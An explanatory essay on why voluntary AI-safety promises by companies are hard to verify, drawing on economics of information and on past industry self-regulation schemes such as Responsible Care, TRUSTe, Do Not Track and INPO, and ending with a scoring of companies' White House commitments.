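# The "Just Trust Us" Problem in Self-Regulating Technology Companies

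## Why a company's promise can be hard to check

The "just trust us" problem arises when a company makes a promise about safety or ethics and outsiders cannot check whether it keeps that promise. The problem is older than the computer industry, but it matters a good deal in artificial intelligence (AI) because much of global AI policy rests on steps that companies take voluntarily at governments' suggestion, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Even a company that keeps every promise faces the problem, since it may be unable to show outsiders that it differs from a company that keeps none.

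Take a promise from July 2023. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the industry's word for computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The promise sounds exact, with its percentage, its date and its period. But a member of the public who wanted to check it would need to see:

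1. The baseline. OpenAI did not state how much compute it had "secured" by July 2023, or whether the word covered chips that it had ordered but not yet received.
2. The schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final year. Twenty per cent a year is four times as much as 5% a year.
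3. A rule for what counts. OpenAI called the new team its chief bet but expected "many teams to contribute", so a generous accountant could have credited a lot of other work to the 20%.
4. The records of use, over the whole period. OpenAI reassessed its internal compute budgets every quarter, so a single snapshot would not settle the matter.
5. Some reason, from someone other than OpenAI, to think those records complete.

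OpenAI published none of this with the promise. The public learned whether OpenAI had kept the promise only because staff spoke anonymously to Kahn. They said the team never came close to getting its share.

OpenAI's pledge was a *voluntary commitment*, a public promise about conduct that no law requires the company to make or keep. *Self-regulation* is the wider arrangement in which companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body. *Disclosure* means a company publishes information about itself. *Verification* means establishing that a claim is true from evidence that the claimant does not control. A quarterly chart of the team's compute would have been useful disclosure, but a reader who doubted the promise would have had the same reason to doubt the chart.

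An audit is an organised examination of a company's claims or practices, and how useful it is to outsiders depends on who carries it out. In a first-party audit, the company's own staff examine it. In a second-party audit, the examiner does business with the company, as when a manufacturer inspects a supplier's factory. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines the company and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want third-party audits of the developers of the most capable AI systems, and think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework".

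### Lemons and credence goods

*Information asymmetry* means that one party, here the company, knows facts that the other cannot observe. The classic analysis is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) ranked as probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. Akerlof's example is the used car. An owner who has driven a car for a year has a fair idea whether it is sound or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell. Sound cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of sound cars to want to sell.

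In his worked example, the quality *x* of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 3*x*/2, so both could gain from a sale at some price. At a price *p*, however, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2 and is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Changing the price does not help, so nobody buys anything. If the owners knew as little as the buyers, the average car would be worth 1 to an owner and 1.5 to a buyer, and they could agree on a price in between. The imbalance in knowledge, rather than uncertainty alone, therefore prevents the sales.

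If customers, investors and officials cannot tell careful AI developers from careless ones, they will give both the same credit for safety, and a careful developer will bear the cost of its caution for little return. Akerlof made the general point that when buyers cannot judge quality, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. He also counted the honest business that never takes place as a cost of dishonesty, along with the losses of people who are cheated. The analogy with cars is imperfect because a developer's caution also protects people who buy nothing from it, so even perfectly informed customers might pay for less caution than everyone else would like.

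Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences as market answers to the lemons problem. A brand name works because disappointed customers can retaliate by not buying again. But they have to find out that the product was bad. Used-car buyers can usually do so, while people relying on a safety promise may not. Shoppers can judge clothes before they buy them and wine once they drink it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term *credence good* for a third case, in which buyers cannot judge quality even after use.

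Economists use the term "credence goods" in two ways, according to *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). Sometimes it covers expert services such as car repair, where customers do not know what they need but can tell afterwards whether the car runs. It also covers goods that differ in how they were produced, such as organic food, tuna caught without harming dolphins, and low-emission electricity. Buyers of these goods know what they want but never observe whether they got it. Most safety promises by AI companies are of this second kind. A chatbot's user cannot tell from its answers how many chips the company's safety team had last quarter. Even a firm that does behave ethically often has no credible way to convey it, according to *Strategic Activism in an Uncertain World* (Van der Made, 2019).

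Partial evidence helps, within limits. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the everyday advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. The old part shows that the mechanic did replace it, but only a customer who can judge its wear can tell whether it needed replacing. Compute records would be similar evidence. They could show that safety researchers used a fifth of the chips, but not whether the research was any good.

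Someone other than the consumer may check a company's promise. *Saints and Markets* (Feddersen and Gilligan, 2001) models an activist whose information changes what firms do, even about traits that consumers never observe. Van der Made gives a real case: the Rainforest Action Network revealed that the office-supplies firm Staples sold paper made from old-growth trees, and Staples agreed to stop using wood from endangered forests. Activists can trace timber from outside the firm, but the allocation of chips within a data centre leaves far less evidence for outsiders to follow. A check can be useful without being cheap. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models buyers who can pay to verify an expert's advice, and they do best when verification has a moderate cost. If it costs too much, they turn down services worth having, and if it is free, the expert sets prices that take the whole gain.

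### Cheap talk and costly signals

If we simply ask a company, its answer may be what game theorists call *cheap talk*, a statement that does not directly affect anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such statements can still be informative. In its example, a firm must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only Sally knows her ability. Suppose a high-ability Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and nothing from the other, while a low-ability Sally gets 1 from the undemanding job and nothing from the demanding one. Sally will then tell the truth and the firm can believe her, because both are worse off if she gets the wrong job. Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that a low-ability Sally also gets 2 from it. Sally will then claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the firm learns nothing from the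 claim.

A safety pledge looks more like the case with the well-paid job, because both careful and careless developers want the public to think them careful. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives the general result that words alone convey no information if the listener's response is a simple yes or no and the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. In practice, interests are rarely so completely opposed. A developer might face ruin after an accident if its customers had trusted it too far, for example. When interests partly overlap, vague statements can in theory be believable when precise ones are not. Farrell and Rabin also remark that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. Some pledges may therefore be informative, and how much to believe one depends on which other developers would have made the same pledge.

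Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

P(careful | pledge) = P(pledge | careful) × P(careful) ÷ P(pledge)

Suppose that 40 of 100 developers are careful and 60 are careless. If 90% of each group make a pledge, 36 careful and 54 careless developers make it, so 40% of those who pledge are careful, the same share as among all developers. Now suppose the pledge is awkward for careless developers, perhaps because it lets inspectors in, and only 15% of them make it. Then 36 careful and 9 careless developers pledge, so 80% of those who pledge are careful. Not pledging is also informative in this case, because only 4 of the 55 developers who don't pledge are careful, or about 7%.

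A signal separates the two kinds of firm only when it costs them different amounts. If the pledge were so burdensome that only 15% of each kind made it, 6 careful and 9 careless firms would do so, and the chance that a pledging firm is careful would be back at 40%. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), the original paper on costly signals, is based on this idea, and *Signaling, Screening, and Information* gives a simple version of it. Education costs one group of workers more, in money and effort, than another, and employers can see education but not productivity. Suppose a year costs the first group 2 units and the second 1, and employers pay a premium of 6 to anyone with four years. Four years cost the first group 8 and the second 4, so only the second group finds them worthwhile, and employers can identify its members by their diplomas.

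Writers on international relations, who study how states make threats believable, distinguish two ways for a signal to be costly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* calls these sinking costs, where the sender gives up something at the start that it can't recover, and tying hands, where the sender loses something only if it later breaks its word. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied both ideas to AI and counted public commitments to test and evaluate AI models as a way of tying hands. But a public promise ties a company's hands only to the extent that somebody would notice if the company broke it, and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it was keeping its 20% pledge.

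Another way to move beyond cheap talk, in which any speaker can send any message, is to use what Wolitzky calls verifiable or "hard" information, where the messages a speaker can send depend on the facts. A company that gave its safety team 3% of its compute can announce 20%, but it cannot produce genuine records showing 20%. Verification is valuable because it turns a promise from cheap talk into hard information.

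### When keeping a promise pays

Consider a company that thinks only about money and has already made its promise. Let *S* be what it saves by breaking the promise, *L* what it loses if someone detects the breach, and *p* the probability of detection. Keeping the promise pays when

*p* × *L* > *S*

Suppose a company would save $10 million by breaking a promise and lose $50 million if it were caught. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss is $2.5 million, so the company does better by breaking the promise. At 30%, the expected loss is $15 million, so it does better by keeping the promise. The break-even point is 20%. If the chance of detection stayed at 5%, the loss would have to exceed $200 million to make keeping the promise the better choice. If nobody could detect a breach, no penalty would be large enough.

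The condition leaves out a lot. Some staff will refuse on grounds of conscience to go along with a breach, or will tell a journalist, which raises *p*. A company that expects to make promises for decades has a reputation to protect, so *L* may be far larger than the immediate loss. Other omitted factors make a breach more attractive. In a race between developers, the saving might be a lead over a rival, worth many times $10 million, and executives who expect to leave before the breach is discovered may not care much about *L*. The company also has some control over *p*, since it decides what to publish and whom to give access.

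Careless checking can be nearly as bad as none, because mistaken accusations weaken the incentive to keep a promise. If a company that keeps its promise still faces a probability *f* that people will wrongly think it has not, the condition becomes (*p* − *f*) × *L* > *S*. With detection at 30% and false accusation at 15%, the left side falls to $7.5 million, too little to make keeping the promise worthwhile.

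Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on whether watching sellers or punishing them matters more. They had 936 people play buyers and sellers of an expert service, and varied four conditions in every combination: whether sellers were liable for providing too little, whether buyers could see which service they had received, whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and whether buyers had a choice of seller. In theory, either liability or visibility should have been enough to make the market work well. In practice, liability had a large effect, visibility had a minor one at most, and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices but did not stop sellers without liability from providing too little.

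These results may not apply directly to AI companies. The players traded something like car repairs, where the customer eventually learns whether the problem is fixed. In the reputation condition, customers knew only their own history with a seller and had no press to inform them about other customers' experiences. Liability in the experiment also made it impossible for sellers to provide too little, which no real court can do. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a company will behave well once outsiders can see its conduct.

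### Four tests of a checkable promise

Wang and colleagues studied eight commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House starting in 2023. They advised that future commitments be precise, tailored to each company and open to public verification. That advice and the compliance condition suggest four tests. A promise is checkable to the extent that it is specific, outsiders can observe what it covers, it names someone to check it, and breaking it has a consequence. The table applies these tests to OpenAI's pledge and to five undertakings from the White House commitments.

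| Promise | Specific? | Observable from outside? | Checker named? | Consequence of breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give 20% of compute to safety research | In part: no baseline or yearly split | No | No | None stated |
| Empower trust and safety teams | No | Hardly | No | None stated |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI | In part: no standard of protection | No, short of a theft that becomes public | No | None stated |
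| Have outsiders attack a model to find its flaws | In part: no amount or depth | Only if the company or the testers report it | No | None stated |
| Report a model's capabilities and limits | Largely | Yes for the report's existence, no for its accuracy | No, but any reader can look | None stated |
| Offer bounties to outsiders who report flaws | Yes | Yes | No, but any participant can tell | None stated |

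Every promise has the same entry in the last column because voluntary measures, as Wang and colleagues note, carry no penalties for non-compliance. Any loss to a company that breaks a promise must come from embarrassment or from customers or staff leaving. Promises to make something public are the easiest to observe. What a company does internally is harder to observe, and it is also what worried outsiders would most like to know about. If critics reward only what they can check, companies have reason to offer more bounties and reports and to stay vague about security and staffing.

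Specificity is the easiest of the four tests to meet because, unlike the other three, it doesn't require the company to give anything up. Wang and colleagues ask that a commitment state both its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. OpenAI could have done this by adding one paragraph with a baseline in chip-hours, a minimum for each year and a list of the teams whose work counted.

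### The case for secrecy and for voluntary rules

Companies have legitimate reasons for not publishing everything. The most obvious is security, since a full description of how a developer guards its model weights, or watches for thieves among its own employees, would help a thief. A detailed report on how testers got a model to help with a weapon, or on which requests slip past its filters, could serve as instructions for misuse. A breakdown of compute by project would let rivals infer a company's research plans, which are trade secrets. Some information also came from a government or another firm in confidence, so the company is not free to release it.

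This secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether a company has kept its promise. Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on public documents alone, acknowledge that a firm with no published evidence may be doing everything it promised. They also think companies could probably release somewhat more without harming their finances, reputation or security. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and add that outsiders would often need an expert to interpret them anyway. But they observe that companies routinely open sensitive records to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their systems. The reasons for secrecy therefore apply much more strongly to publishing records than to showing them to a competent outsider bound to confidentiality.

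The case for voluntary rules is that they are flexible and fast. Companies can try different ways of reaching the same goal, pursue aims other than minimising their legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. They can also start at once. The White House commitments applied from the day the companies made them and were to last until regulation covered the same issues. AI methods change within months, so a rule that takes years to write may regulate a technology that nobody uses any more. Brundage and colleagues also warn against relying on governments alone for the expertise and agility needed to oversee AI, though they propose independent auditors rather than self-regulation.

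Wang and colleagues object that a company may sign up and do nothing, or do only part of what it promised, while the public gains the impression that it has acted. Even a sincere company may find some promises hard to keep when its suppliers and competitors have made none. Law can add the missing penalty, but it does not by itself provide the information needed to enforce it. Citing Darby and Karni, Van der Made notes that public attempts to correct such markets can run into the same limits as private ones. An official who cannot see how a developer divides its chips would have at least as much trouble enforcing a 20% rule as the public had checking a 20% promise.

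## How voluntary pledges and seals worked before AI

Several industries wrote rules for themselves long before AI companies made any pledges, and researchers could measure the results in a few of them. They have learned the most about the US chemical industry, because the law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year. Outsiders therefore had figures for companies that had promised to do better and for those that had not.

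### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation. In 1989 the industry's US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care, a programme it required every member to adopt.

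Members had to follow six codes containing over 100 management practices, which prescribed activities rather than results. The code on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

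King and Lenox took the emissions reports of 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, for the years 1987 to 1996. They could not simply add up pounds of chemicals, since some are far more toxic than others and big plants emit more than small ones. They solved this in three steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the amount that a company may spill before it must take emergency action. One pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
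2. They estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far above or below that figure it was.
3. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants and measured how the average changed from one year to the next.

The firms in Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms, and they improved more slowly, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on little data, because it can detect an effect of membership only in firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that membership made firms worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

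The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made Responsible Care look much better. But after 1990 the average yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it, which then reduced their emissions. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect on the industry as a whole, though it still gives no reason to trust a member more than a non-member.

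King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. An association that cannot keep bad performers out will attract some that want to hide among better ones, and an association that cannot observe its members' conduct will have some that adopt the codes on paper without following them. Other scholars had expected shame, shared values and the exchange of good practice to work in place of sanctions. The data are evidence against that expectation in this case, but they do not isolate the cause, because every member faced the same weak sanctions and King and Lenox had no members under strong sanctions to compare them with.

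Later research found worse results for pollution and better results for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of joining from the kind of firm that joins, it used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant in question. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method and found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a smaller estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. An explosion wrecks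 a company's own plant and gets into the news, so companies may have had private reasons to take the safety codes seriously but not the pollution code.

The programme also helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other chemical firms after the industry's crisis, and less once the programme existed. King and Lenox had worried about this, because a trade association can protect its members by improving their reputation without reducing their emissions.

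### Adding outside certification

When the Duke Chronicle reported on the research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added third-party verification of security. From 2005 it also required members to hire accredited auditing firms to inspect their headquarters and plants. All members had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years.

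The change allowed a fairly clean test of outside checking. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after 2005, 821 plants in all, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their frequency or severity.

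Vidovic and colleagues' earlier draft (2013) gives a likely reason. The auditors certify that a company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the certificate doesn't require any particular level of emissions, so a company can pass with modest goals. The draft also reports that law and regulation covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for a voluntary scheme to add.

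Outside certification does sometimes work. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. ISO 14001 also certifies management systems, so a narrow audit cannot be the whole explanation. One difference is that companies choose to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas the chemical association imposed certification on all its members.

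Responsible Care certification continues. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. A fall among members is weak evidence by itself that the programme works, as the 1990s showed.

### Privacy seals on websites

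A shopper in the early 2000s could not tell what a website would do with an email address. TRUSTe, the best known of several "trust authorities", offered a seal that approved sites could display. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) describes how TRUSTe certified websites. A company described its own data practices, agreed to let TRUSTe handle user complaints and paid up to $7,999 a year, a fee TRUSTe earned only if it approved the site. TRUSTe had a small staff and relied mainly on applicants' statements and user complaints. It received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and Edelman's study, and did not find that any required a member to change its practices. It had revoked two certificates in ten years.

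To test whether the seal was a reliable sign of how sites behaved when nobody seemed to be watching, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor. He disclosed that he sat on the company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to every web form it found and counted the junk mail that came back. It also used isolated virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the lists of certified sites.

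| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A visitor who knew these figures would have trusted a site less on seeing the seal. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with email forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. After testers gave an email address to Maxmoolah.com, a certified site that promised free gifts, that address received 485 emails a week as a result.

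Economists call this pattern *adverse selection*: the offer disproportionately attracts the people or firms its users would least want. A seal does little for an honest shop with a famous name but a lot for a site that makes its money selling addresses, because it may persuade visitors who would otherwise have stayed away. Since both could get the seal on about the same terms, it did not separate good firms from bad. Edelman also found that the problem grew. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006, although he had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. The early members' good reputation helped TRUSTe sell seals to later ones.

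TRUSTe (2006) rejected these conclusions when an early version of the study appeared, writing that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful site had to change something before it got the seal. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's figures, because sites can improve to qualify and still be worse than sites that never applied. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe had different standards. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so Edelman measured whether the seal meant what ordinary visitors thought it meant, not whether members followed the rules.

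BBBOnLine, a rival seal programme, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. With so few sites, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. The closer review was slow and hard to expand. The programme had issued only 631 certificates by the time of the study and later closed to new applicants.

In November 2014 the FTC announced a case against TRUSTe itself. TRUSTe claimed on its website that it rechecked every certified company each year. According to the complaint, it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and its chief executive expressed regret that it had not lived up to "our own standards",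 as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The following March, the FTC (2015) finalised an order that bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

TRUSTe's payment comes to less than $200 for each missed recheck, and it arrived up to eight years late. If a proper recheck cost more than that in staff time, the payment alone would not have made the promise worth keeping, though the damage to TRUSTe's name and the threat of penalties under the new order also discourage a breach. The FTC could bring the case because TRUSTe had made a definite promise to carry out a review every year, and the agency could check whether it had done so.

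### Do Not Track

With the Do Not Track signal, even participation was up to the companies that had the most to lose from it. When a user ticked a box in the browser, it added a short message, "DNT: 1", to each request for a web page. The message meant that the user did not want the site or its advertisers to track them across the web. Nothing in the technology made companies comply, and users could not easily check whether they had, since companies keep their records of visitors on their own servers.

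Mozilla added the Do Not Track signal, which asks websites not to track the user, to its Firefox browser in 2011, and the other large browser makers followed. The same year, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, convened a group to agree on what a site should do when it received the signal. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, promised at a White House event that its members would honour a browser signal, but the promise did not define what honouring it meant. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data, while advertisers wanted to stop only some uses of it, such as targeted advertisements.

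Microsoft then announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default expressed Microsoft's choice rather than the user's, and the Alliance told its members that they did not have to honour it. The advertisers had a point, but they also had a lot of money at stake, because a default signal would have cost them far more than one that few people switched on. The Alliance left the standards group in September 2013. Yahoo, one of the few large companies that had honoured the signal, stopped in 2014, and in 2015 the US communications regulator declined to require compliance.

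The Do Not Track standards group closed in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work. Apple removed the setting from its Safari browser that year, partly because trackers could use the signal to help tell users apart. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025. A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, has done better in California, where the law requires many businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell a user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring that signal, among other things.

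### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The most successful example of self-regulation in this literature comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the US utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They believed another accident anywhere could end the whole industry. The title of the main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this belief.

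The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked when it considered INPO as a model for the oil industry after the 2010 disaster. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

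INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all the utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also consulted the grades and charged better sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer an equivalent form of oversight or risk losing its coverage, and none had ever left.

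The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, backed up INPO's oversight. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO makes sure that any breach of federal rules it learns of is reported to the NRC.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO's peer pressure and the NRC's authority worked together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but did not get a satisfactory response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, submitted a plan to restart it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. After years of failure, peer pressure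 succeeded once the plant needed the NRC's consent to reopen.

The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped make the nuclear industry safer. Emergency reactor shutdowns had become much rarer, and collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. The commission also reported that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thought some inspections were too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Experiments on who pays auditors, described later, bear on that question.

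INPO keeps its reports and grades confidential, on the grounds that plant staff would otherwise be less frank with inspectors. A utility's rivals, its insurer and, in part, its regulator can verify its claims. Everyone else has to rely on those three, so INPO does not directly solve the "just trust us" problem for the public.

### What the failures lacked

| Scheme | What companies had to do | Who checked | Cost of failure |
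|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Adopt management practices | The company itself | Expulsion, never used |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Have a certified management system | Accredited auditing firms | Loss of certificate or membership |
| TRUSTe | Follow TRUSTe's privacy rules | TRUSTe, largely from companies' own statements | Loss of seal, twice in ten years |
| Do Not Track | No agreed duty | Nobody | None |
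| INPO | Run plants to a high operating standard | INPO staff and other utilities | Bad grade before peers, dearer insurance, possible closure by the NRC |

The table suggests that successful schemes combine expert inspection with a painful penalty. INPO had other advantages. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that it had few members and that regulation limited competition between them, so a utility lost little business by helping another. Utilities also had a financial reason to run their plants safely. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO also avoids campaigning for nuclear power, whereas the American Petroleum Institute both set safety standards for oil companies and lobbied on their behalf. An industry representative told the Deepwater Horizon commission that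 the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator".

The table covers too few industries, with too many differences between them, to show which condition mattered most. The evidence of failure is also better than the evidence of success. Researchers could compare chemical firms and websites in the schemes with those outside them, but every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so they had no such comparison for nuclear power. Nuclear safety might have improved without INPO, as the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Writers also tend to pick INPO as an example because safety improved.

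Comparisons within one industry are more informative because fewer other things differ. When the chemical association added outside auditors but still set no emission limits, nothing measurable changed, which is evidence against relying on outside auditors alone. Many utilities with nuclear plants also burn coal, and when political opposition blocked regulation of the toxic ash, they adopted a voluntary plan for it and the US Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a Tennessee Valley Authority dam holding ash gave way in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons. The Authority was also running nuclear plants as a member of INPO at the time, so the same organisation had worked under both systems. However, coal ash frightens people less than a reactor does, and fear of an accident may explain much of the care that utilities took with nuclear plants.

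The Deepwater Horizon commission doubted that other industries could copy INPO unchanged. Oil companies are more varied than nuclear utilities, their technology changes faster, and they fear that inspectors on loan from rivals would learn their secrets. The nuclear industry is now becoming more like the oil industry. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, and that an adviser to another thought it too early to commit to INPO's framework. The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and its chair justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees was right about the regulator's part in INPO's success, fewer inspections could weaken that culture.

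## How AI companies kept the promises made in public accords

AI companies made their best-known safety promises in accords with governments. The first came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. AI had no equivalent of the legally required emissions reports that researchers could use to check Responsible Care. Wang and colleagues therefore had to rely on what the 16 companies chose to publish when they studied whether the companies had kept these commitments.

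### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House text ran to three pages and gave no test for whether a company had done enough. Wang and colleagues turned it into a score in five steps:

1. They cut the text into 30 indicators, between two and seven for each commitment, and took the wording of each straight from the original.
2. They wrote a criterion for each indicator that allows a yes or a no. A company "empowers" its trust and safety team, for example, if its documents name such a team and indicate that it has adequate resources or authority.
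3. They collected documents, by hand and with an AI search engine, up to 31 December 2024. They used only what a company had deliberately published about itself, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis.
4. Two of them separately gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator, with a source and a quotation. That made 480 decisions. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and all four authors discussed the rest.
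5. They took a company's score to be its share of the 30 points.

About half of all decisions were scored 1, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. An agreement rate of 76% therefore leaves considerable disagreement, which the study attributes largely to vague wording in the commitments.

The average company scored 52%. OpenAI came top with 25 points out of 30 (83%) and Apple last with 4 (13%). The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

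| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Could a company keep it without outsiders knowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack its own models to find flaws ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% | Yes |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% | Yes |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | Yes |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Hardly |
| Mark AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% | Hardly |
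| Report capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% | No |
| Research societal risks, protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% | In part |
| Help with society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 3 | 35% | In part |

Wang and colleagues report two average scores for model weight protection. Their abstract gives 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while their results table gives 23%, with ten at zero. Only the score for Palantir, a data-analysis company, differs. The abstract gives it zero, but the table gives it full marks because it does not develop frontier models. In both versions, no company with frontier weights to protect documented all three of the protections it had promised.

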